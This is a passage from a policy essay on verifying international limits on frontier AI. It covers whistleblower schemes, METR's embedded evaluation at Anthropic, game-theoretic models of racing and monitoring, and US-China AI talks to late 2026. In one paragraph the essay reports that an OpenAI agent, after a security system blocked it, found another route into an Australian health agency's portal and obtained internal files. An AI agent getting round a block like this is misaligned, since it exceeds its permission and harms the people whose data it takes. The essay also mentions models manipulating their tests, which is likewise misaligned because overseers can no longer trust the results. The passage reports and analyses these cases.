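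Screening requests to models would probably matter most now, because the MIRI draft leaves existing models running and they already seem to do much of the research. Companies use screening programs to block requests for help with weapons or hacking, so adding AI research to the blocked topics would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the program sees every request would be much harder, and would again raise the problem of recording all of a data centre's traffic.

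Scher would also like to prevent anyone from building models that can automate research. One suggestion is to limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require models to score low on tests of research skill. That might work for new models, but it is too late for those already trained.

Secret data centres remain the hardest problem. Reviews of declared code and declared chips can force a cheat to work entirely in secret, which is slower and more expensive. But Scher relies mainly on informers and spies to find the secret project.

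### Informers, interviews and watched researchers

Whistleblowers rank first among the methods for finding secret projects. Scher proposes secure and anonymous channels, cash rewards, and asylum for informers and their families. The rewards are modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informers 10–30% of the penalties the government collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would produce no fines to share, so governments would have to fund the rewards another way.

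The number of people who know the secret makes a large difference. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others:

chance of at least one report in a year = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of people would report a secret project they worked on, the chance that a team includes at least one of them is 87% for a team of 200, but under 10% for a team of ten that leaves most of the work to AI systems. The 1% is only an example, and people who work on secret projects are not a random sample, but automation would make whistleblowing a weaker check whatever the true figure. Even large conspiracies can stay secret for a long time. A defector exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme 17 years after the country signed the ban on such weapons.

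The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site, and Scher would extend this to researchers and officials likely to know of a secret project. Someone from the researcher's own government might sit in to protect the researcher from a bullying inspector, but the researcher would then be very unlikely to reveal a government project.

Lie detectors would not solve this. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not shown that the tests screen people reliably. Suppose inspectors tested 30,000 researchers, of whom 30 worked on a secret project, with a machine that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people. It would flag 24 of the 30 and nearly 3,000 innocent researchers. More than 99% of the people flagged would therefore be innocent, though Scher thinks that even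 a weak signal could justify a closer look.

The more intrusive methods extend into experts' private lives. Intelligence agencies could read known experts' communications, track their finances and question people close to them. Undercover agents could offer them illegal research jobs to see who accepted. At work, the experts might have to use monitored computers in secure rooms, without their phones. Some of this is already normal in classified government work, but people choose those jobs knowing the conditions. A treaty would impose such conditions on tens of thousands of civilians because of their skills.

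*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greatest where courts are weak, since a government could read a critic's messages and cite its treaty obligations as justification. Democracies would also be tempted to misuse them. Choussat and Khoja single out Chinese nationals at American companies as possible spies, and a monitoring programme that followed this reasoning would treat people as suspects because of their nationality.

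Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. This would guard against foreign inspectors overreaching and local police ignoring violations. Whistleblower channels pose much less risk to civil liberties because they require no surveillance, and governments could set them up quickly. However, whistleblowers would be better protected in some countries than in others. An American engineer who exposed a secret project might have a lawyer and a sympathetic press, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about one would probably face an espionage charge, and asylum would help only those who could leave the country.

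### The evaluators inside Anthropic

A small domestic version of deep access has been under way since the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. The evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm, and METR.

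METR's part is better documented. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team had six people, with company laptops, desks, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

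The assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published in November, is an example of what such access produces. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

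With this access, evaluators found something outsiders could not have known, that Anthropic's public wording had made its position sound safer than its private analysis did. In August the company's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a similar figure with less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its review of the report, METR also thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

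Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment under a much broader right than the one announced in October, which covered only narrow categories. METR recorded that the company could remove any information that was not already public.

Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough to act as a check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some company staff. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, while the company concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal backing.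 In November Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, and such legislation could remove the company's power to send them away.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements about safety are too general to confirm or refute, so evaluators should produce and publish evidence instead of auditing claims. The terms of an agreement would have to be specific enough to check. Inspectors can check whether a company trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but two honest inspectors might disagree about what counts as "research that advances general AI".

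### When the inspector works for a rival

Anthropic protects itself from METR by controlling what METR publishes. That would be useless against a rival state's inspector, because the rival has the secret as soon as its inspector reads it. The host would have to restrict what inspectors see, perhaps with automated review that reports only violations, or with the "managed access" that chemical companies use. But every restriction removes some of the context that makes human inspectors useful, and gives a dishonest host another place to hide things.

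Staff would also talk less freely to foreign inspectors. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. But an engineer questioned by a Chinese inspector in San Francisco, or by an American one in Shenzhen, would have to wonder whether a frank answer was a crime. The host government might brief staff beforehand on what to say.

METR is examining a company that invited it in, and has mostly had to worry about flattering language. Treaty inspectors would have to consider that the company, the local police and the intelligence services might be working together to deceive them. They would also need far more staff, since METR spent most of its eleven weeks on one question at one company.

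In some respects, though, treaty inspectors would be in a stronger position than METR. The company could not dismiss them, and a government that expelled them would clearly warn its rival. They would have no friends at the company and no prospect of working there later. They would also report to a government that could read all their evidence and act on it, whereas the British committee saw only the redacted version.

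## Why rivals would sign, and how fast cheating must be caught

Inspectors can discover a violation, but governments decide whether to admit them and how to respond to what they find. Those decisions depend on how much a state expects to gain by racing, how much it fears the result, and whether it believes its rival is holding back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to compare these considerations.

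### A dilemma or a coordination problem

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops it carefully or races, which means neglecting safety to go faster. One of them is certain to succeed first. The winner receives A and the loser B. A careful country has a chance x of beating a racing one, and x is less than a half. If either country races, both bear a cost c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. Leaving that cost aside, a country that races against a careful rival improves its expected reward by:

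gain from racing = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%, so the gain from racing is 2.4. The table shows what one country can expect if the danger is low and if it is high. The rival faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger (c = 1), careful | 6 | 2.6 |
| Low danger (c = 1), racing | 7.4 | 5 |
| High danger (c = 4), careful | 6 | −0.4 |
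| High danger (c = 4), racing | 4.4 | 2 |

When the danger is low, racing gives a country a better result whatever its rival does. Both countries race and get 5, although they would have got 6 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a bare promise would not solve it because each side would gain by breaking its word. When the danger is high, a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but to race if its rival races. The countries could therefore end up both careful or both racing. This is a coordination problem, in which each country wants to be careful but needs some assurance that the other will be too.

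The same figures show how much assurance is enough. In the high-danger case, being careful gains a country 1.6 if its rival is careful and costs it 2.4 if its rival races. Being careful is therefore the better choice if the rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. In general:

minimum confidence = (0.5 − x) × (A − B) ÷ c

If leaders thought the danger was six times greater, 10% would be enough. If c fell below 2.4, the formula would give more than 100%, so no degree of confidence would be enough and the countries would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

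A change in leaders' beliefs can therefore turn a dilemma into a coordination problem even if the technology stays the same. Leaders might come to fear a catastrophe more, decide that cutting corners on safety does little to improve their chance of winning, or conclude that coming second is not so bad. Negotiators can influence the last of these. With c at 2, the example is a dilemma. If an agreement guaranteed the loser enough of the benefits to raise B from 2 to 5, the gain from racing would fall to 1.5 and restraint could hold. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to encourage a mutual deal by threatening "throttling", or holding China back. This threat would make refusing a deal worse for China, but it would not make second place more attractive.

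In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, holds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. On the figures above, Martin and Kelly are right about restraint if both governments, not just one, think the danger exceeds the gain from racing. If Washington put c at 4 and Beijing put it at 1, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington's best reply would be to race too. Abraham and colleagues leave this problem out by assuming that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way.

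*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring them the most economic growth, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to persuade people who favour racing by accepting their main premise, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. A system able to defeat a superpower would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the few people in charge of a successful one could overthrow their own government. On the racers' own assumptions, c is therefore enormous. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for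 a race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table seems to list the two states in reverse order.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back, so an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

Even a state that fears losing control of a superintelligence might race to build one. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Verification could change their minds by showing that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

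Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other's cheating in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues point out that this deterrent is weaker for AGI, because its arrival would end the game. In the low-danger example, racing brings a net gain of 1.4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint can hold as long as careful development yields about 0.16 more per round than racing does until AGI arrives. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 1.4 more. If forecasts of AI that can replace the best research teams in 2027 are right, this motive for cooperation is weakening.

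### What inspection gives away

If assurance is so valuable, states should be seeking more of it. The world spent $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of global GDP. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't agree to keep the same balance of power while spending less. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access. Something must therefore make states reluctant to give that access.

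Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might arm and another that watches it. Leaving aside the lower value of future rewards, a deal without inspectors can work if:

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from the new weapons − cost of trying

The deal is worth what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the watching state can use those savings to reward compliance. Admitting inspectors makes cheating more likely to be detected, so a deal can hold even when the temptation to cheat is stronger. But inspectors may also recruit spies or learn where bases are vulnerable, which would help the watching state in a conflict. With enough access, that state would gain by breaking the deal and using what it had learned. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, no deal is possible if every level of access is either too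 little to reveal cheating or too much for the host's safety, even though a deal would save both sides money.

Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing weaknesses in virtually every superpower negotiation they studied. They find that the superpowers agreed to inspections only where officials thought the trade-off was mild.

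*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for arms control. In Katzke and Futerman's summary, arms control is harder when military and civilian versions look alike, because inspectors need to see more, and when the technology is present throughout the economy and the armed forces, because whatever inspectors see is more likely to reveal other secrets. AI in general has both problems. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would have less of either problem, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. States could also keep military AI out of the buildings where companies train frontier models.

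That view was reasonable in December 2024 but looks weaker now. Companies train frontier models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, and existing models already do some of the research. Katzke and Futerman themselves warned that training across many sites, or with much less compute, would make control harder. Instruments that reveal only whether a rule has been broken would ease the trade-off, but the most useful ones are unfinished.

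### How a pause shortens the time to respond

Even a state that accepts inspectors has to know that it could respond to cheating in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates this response time for a hypothetical leader and a follower six months behind, who both stop improving their models. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has as long as the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting the leader's own programme.

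The follower can advance by doing its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, which Gan sets at 10.6%. At first, this accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. As the follower approaches a leader that has stopped, there is less left to learn and it slows down. If its own research advances at a constant speed a, and the gap at the start is G, then:

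catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

In Gan's full example, in which research also speeds up, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. The leader could therefore pause even without an agreement, but for no more than a year.

A mutual pause could last longer, but the response window would shrink as it went on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and that compute doubles every six months:

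compute after t months = starting compute × 2^(t ÷ 6)

Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so quadrupling the chips doubles the speed. A follower that starts cheating later has the same gap to close but, with more compute by then, can do research faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two years. Outsiders comparing the two countries' models would see no change.

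Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances and escapes detection until too late gets 3.2, while one that waits as its rival pulls ahead gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would race if nobody was checking. With monitoring, a follower caught in time gets only 1.0, because the leader resumes development too. Cheating therefore does not pay if:

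2.5 ≥ 1.0 × chance of timely detection + 3.2 × chance of escape

If monitors would detect cheating m times a month on average, the chance of escaping through a window of w months is e^(−mw). The condition then becomes:

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

A shorter window thus requires more monitoring, which costs each country 27m. Since a mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither will pay for m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Putting the two limits together gives the shortest window in which cooperation can work:

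w ≥ 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost the countries more than the pause was worth to them.

### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
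| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control at stake in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The countries are equal, and a secret advance becomes decisive after 12 months at the original full speed | 12.4 |

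When monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until less time remains in the planned 36-month pause than the follower needs to catch up. Matched safety research helps because it makes a shared pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan models this by lowering the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises each country's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries can then afford more monitoring and have less to gain by cheating, so a window of 5.44 months is long enough.

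These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. No evidence supports the values placed on survival and control. Of the inputs Gan varied one at a time, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute moved the date most. The speed of AI development before the pause hardly mattered, since doubling the length of that period moved the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it requires only that a cheat's research capacity keeps growing while the leader stands still.

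If governments froze the number of chips, Gan's window would stop shrinking. This supports the proposal in Forethought's critique of Plan A to begin with a chip freeze. Plan A has to overcome a shrinking window, because chips would accumulate during its planned five-year pause. Even with a freeze, better methods developed in secret could shorten the window.

Deterring cheating is also a much weaker goal than preventing it. At the start of Gan's pause, the minimum monitoring has a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. That is enough to remove the expected profit from cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. Even with the most monitoring that either country would pay for, cheating would succeed about half the time. A state that believed a single success by its rival could end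 its independence might reasonably refuse these terms. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, which leaves out the harm from inspectors learning a country's secrets.

However, the example may exaggerate what a follower gains by cheating. In the calculation, a follower that cheats from the first day takes the lead only temporarily, because the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and reaches the final level first. The follower gains only if it can use its lead before then, although Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive.

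Close rivals may have the best reason to stop, since neither can be confident of winning. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it preserves the existing balance of power. Gan's results do not contradict this, but they show that such a truce would be harder to police. A follower that is six months behind and relies only on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That agreement could not begin at the assumed price of monitoring, but it could at half that price. American export controls limit China's compute, which lengthens the time it would need to catch up, though they may also make Beijing less willing to sign.

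### When resuming development is not a credible threat

Deterrence in Gan's game depends on the leader restarting development when it catches the follower cheating. The leader will do so only if the influence it would regain is worth more than the cost and added danger of a race. In the main example, the benefit is 1.2 and the cost is 0.8, so the threat to restart is believable.

The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan used the 80% risk from the full simulation, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race became survivable enough for the leader to threaten one credibly, but cooperation was possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowered the risk to 28%, the threat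 was believable from the beginning, but the benefit of avoiding a race was so small that monitoring almost immediately stopped being worthwhile.

The governments that fear AI most would therefore be the most willing to sign, but also the least willing to respond to a violation by racing to develop AI themselves. They would need a response that does not recreate the danger.

### What could follow detection

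Ikle (1960) raised this problem for arms control in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, pointing out that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore that country's position, and measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, called what to do after detection the fundamental question of compliance in arms control. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute sceptical of arms control, contends that Washington usually avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect negotiations. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States took six years to leave it after first raising concerns about Russia's new missile. In Gan's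 example, a government would have six months to a year to act.

Most proposals start with consultation. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives an accused member five days to answer, and MIRI mentions challenge inspections within 24 hours when members have credible concerns. Penalties would rise from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. The weak point is the Executive Council's consensus rule, which would presumably let the United States or China block action against itself, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a complaint about its biological weapons. The Council could discipline a smaller country, but the United States and China would have to rely on what they could do to each other directly.

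Sanctions can take years to do serious harm, and a government that expects a decisive advantage may accept that harm. Refusing to supply chips disrupts a violator's plans sooner than it reduces its present abilities, because the violator keeps the chips it already has. The United States and its allies could also cut off China's supply much more easily than China could cut off theirs. Resuming their own development is the only peaceful response that both powers could begin without anyone's help, provided they had kept the staff and equipment ready. According to Gan's figures, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement's life by about four months.

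Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before the models became dangerous. Wagman, who used to run Israel's agency against money laundering, accepts that verification will be imperfect and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance makes sense. Agreeing in advance would spare leaders from arguing about the rule during a crisis, though someone would still have to decide whether the signs had appeared.

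### Sabotage, force and false alarms

Some proposals keep sabotage or an attack as the final threat. An attack could destroy data centres without restarting the race, which makes it tempting to a government that fears superintelligence more than it fears its rival. Katzke and Futerman describe how such a government might consider a cyberattack or a conventional strike limited enough to avoid nuclear retaliation, and might prefer even a risk of retaliation to permanent subjection. Each side would have to guess how the other would react. If the target expected an attack, it would also have a reason to disperse and hide its chips, which would make verification harder.

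The danger exists without an agreement too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that an adversary's belief that American AI can overturn the balance of power is enough to provoke an attack, even if the belief is wrong. They suggest that the United States show restraint in how it would use powerful AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. These measures could lower the fear that leads to an attack, but they leave open how a government should respond to a rival it has caught cheating.

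A government also cannot be sure that an alarm means a rival has cheated. Gan's calculation and Coe and Vaynman's model both assume that honest states never set off an alarm. Suppose instead that a rival has a 2% chance of cheating in a given year, that monitors catch 90% of cheating, and that they raise a false alarm in 5% of honest years. Only about 27% of alarms would be genuine. These figures are invented, but false alarms will outnumber real ones whenever cheating is rare enough compared with the monitors' false alarm rate. One power monitor described earlier often raised false alarms when its reference recording came from a different day.

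A state that is complying can also look guilty because it obstructs inspectors to protect other secrets. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it no longer had banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction sustained the suspicion that Iraq still had such weapons and contributed to the American-led invasion of 2003. An AI company that refused to let inspectors into a room might be protecting a forbidden project, a trade secret or a military contract.

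Governments therefore need responses that they can reverse if an alarm proves false. An urgent inspection or a temporary halt at the suspected site would do relatively little harm to an innocent country. Preparing to restart their own programmes, without yet restarting them, would save time while inspectors investigated. An attack cannot be reversed, and a response window of only a few months would leave little time to rule out a mistake.

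### Countries that stay out

The United States and China could keep their promises to each other and still lose control of frontier AI if somebody else developed it. MIRI thinks an agreement could work without every country, provided its members include the two powers and the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. No outsider could then produce the most advanced chips. Members would not sell these chips to outsiders, and inspectors would make sure that outsiders did not rent computing time in members' data centres. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

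Until then, those chips would be a serious gap. Ten thousand H100s could reach the draft's training limit in three days, and a government that had not signed would not have to declare them. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with many chips join. Most of these countries depend on trade with the United States or China, which gives the two powers considerable influence over them. Smaller countries have less reason to join, because monitoring may be expensive for them and they are not close to building frontier AI.

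Under MIRI's proposal, countries that joined would get access to the members' supervised computing centres for uses such as medical research. Richer members would share the cost of monitoring and provide technical help. Countries that refused would be banned from selling their AI services to members, and possibly face wider sanctions and visa restrictions. The import bans would also protect companies in member countries from competitors not bound by safety rules. The Montreal Protocol drew countries in with a similar mixture of money and trade restrictions, but it required them to give up gases for which substitutes were appearing, while an AI agreement would require them to give up something potentially far more valuable.

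People are harder to contain than chips, and a few experts who moved abroad could greatly strengthen a small programme. The MIRI draft's ban on assisting forbidden research would therefore apply to members' citizens and companies even when they are abroad. Researchers who left to do such work could face arrest, while those who stayed would get help finding safer work. These rules would discourage companies from moving forbidden projects overseas, but would also restrict where law-abiding scientists could travel and work.

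MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suffered severe sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. Iran stayed in the treaty, and opponents repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme. Outsiders made both programmes harder to pursue and may have delayed them, but did not reliably change either government's mind. The world has survived North Korea's bomb because other countries can deter its use, whereas MIRI believes that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. The draft therefore allows action against any country that makes a credible attempt to build one, including countries that never signed or have since left.

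Outsiders may regard this as two powers forbidding everyone else a technology they developed first. The threat would be strongest while Washington and Beijing acted together, since a country under pressure from only one of them could turn to the other for chips and protection. MIRI expects an isolated state with little compute to need many years of research to overcome its disadvantage. Improvements in training methods shorten that time, and would eventually bring dangerous AI within reach of countries that the agreement could at first ignore.

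## Diplomatic routes and what has been agreed by December 2026

The United States and China would have to accept limits themselves before they could impose any on other countries. By early December 2026 they had agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Some advocates want to turn these talks into a bargain between the two countries. Others would start with a coalition of willing states, with the United Nations, or with AI companies, whose promises governments could later write into law.

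### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

A deal between the United States and China would need only two signatures and would cover most of the world's leading AI companies and most of its AI chips. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a more self-interested argument from former American officials, who expect talks on AI safety to help the US government learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably realize this too, so the transparency-security trade-off may make them guarded long before anyone proposes an inspection.

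The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV traced the history of US-Chinese talks on AI in *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The two governments agreed in 2023 to discuss AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to resume government talks on AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the visit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

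Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the results. The two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. None of the eight points mentions chips, inspections or limits on development.

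OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told CCTV that the company had discussed a "red telephone" for AI. The Cold War hotline was an encrypted telegraph link between Moscow and Washington. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on it in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and it was working by August. The hotline agreement did not limit weapons, but the two governments also concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty that summer.

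An AI hotline would face a problem the original did not, which is that a government may not know anything has gone wrong. According to CCTV, one of OpenAI's agents was collecting Australian medical data in June 2026 when a security system blocked it. The agent found another way into a government health agency's data portal and obtained internal files. OpenAI noticed only in August, and told Australia on 10 September. A hotline between governments could not have carried that warning any sooner, so it would need domestic rules requiring companies to look for such incidents and report them quickly.

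Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel and what a warning would contain. Reports differ on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was already running. More than a month later, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two governments were still setting it up, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Bessent's account is probably more reliable because he took part in the negotiations.

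On 2 October, a week after Xi's visit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for cooperation with China while announcing a voluntary accord with American companies. This makes the September understanding look fragile, because the dialogue rests only on a summit announcement and Trump could drop it too.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

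Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, worded the agreement slightly differently and added that the two men had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

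Bessent was more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention this agreement. It reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but not that they committed to do so. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account recorded Trump calling for cooperation but described no specific mechanism.

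| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue (September) | On risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November | On risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump says both sides see a need for them | Not in Xinhua's report |
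| Human control (November) | Bessent says the leaders agreed on it for military decisions | Xi calls for it in general, with no mention of military use |

The September accounts match closely because officials had prepared them. The November accounts match only in tone, and the American claims come from remarks to reporters and a television interview. Neither government could cite a shared text in a dispute over military AI.

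Bessent's wording also varied. In the same interview he spoke of "any military decisions", "major military actions", and launching a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might cover only the start of a campaign. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

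Even the strictest version would not stop people from acting on false information produced by AI. CCTV retold a CNN report that a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the report and discovered that AI had helped to write it. The human check worked, but if the officer had trusted the report, a human would still have made the decision, based on something a machine had invented. A rival would also find it very hard to tell from outside whether a person or a program had approved an attack.

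Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same. The MIRI draft uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that could destroy humanity. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not a negotiation about superintelligence in MIRI's sense, though its name may suggest one. Negotiators who wanted to ban such a system would have to define it by its abilities or by the compute used to build it, because a ban on "super intelligence" in the administration's sense would cover all AI, including spam filters.

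### Whether the dialogue has met

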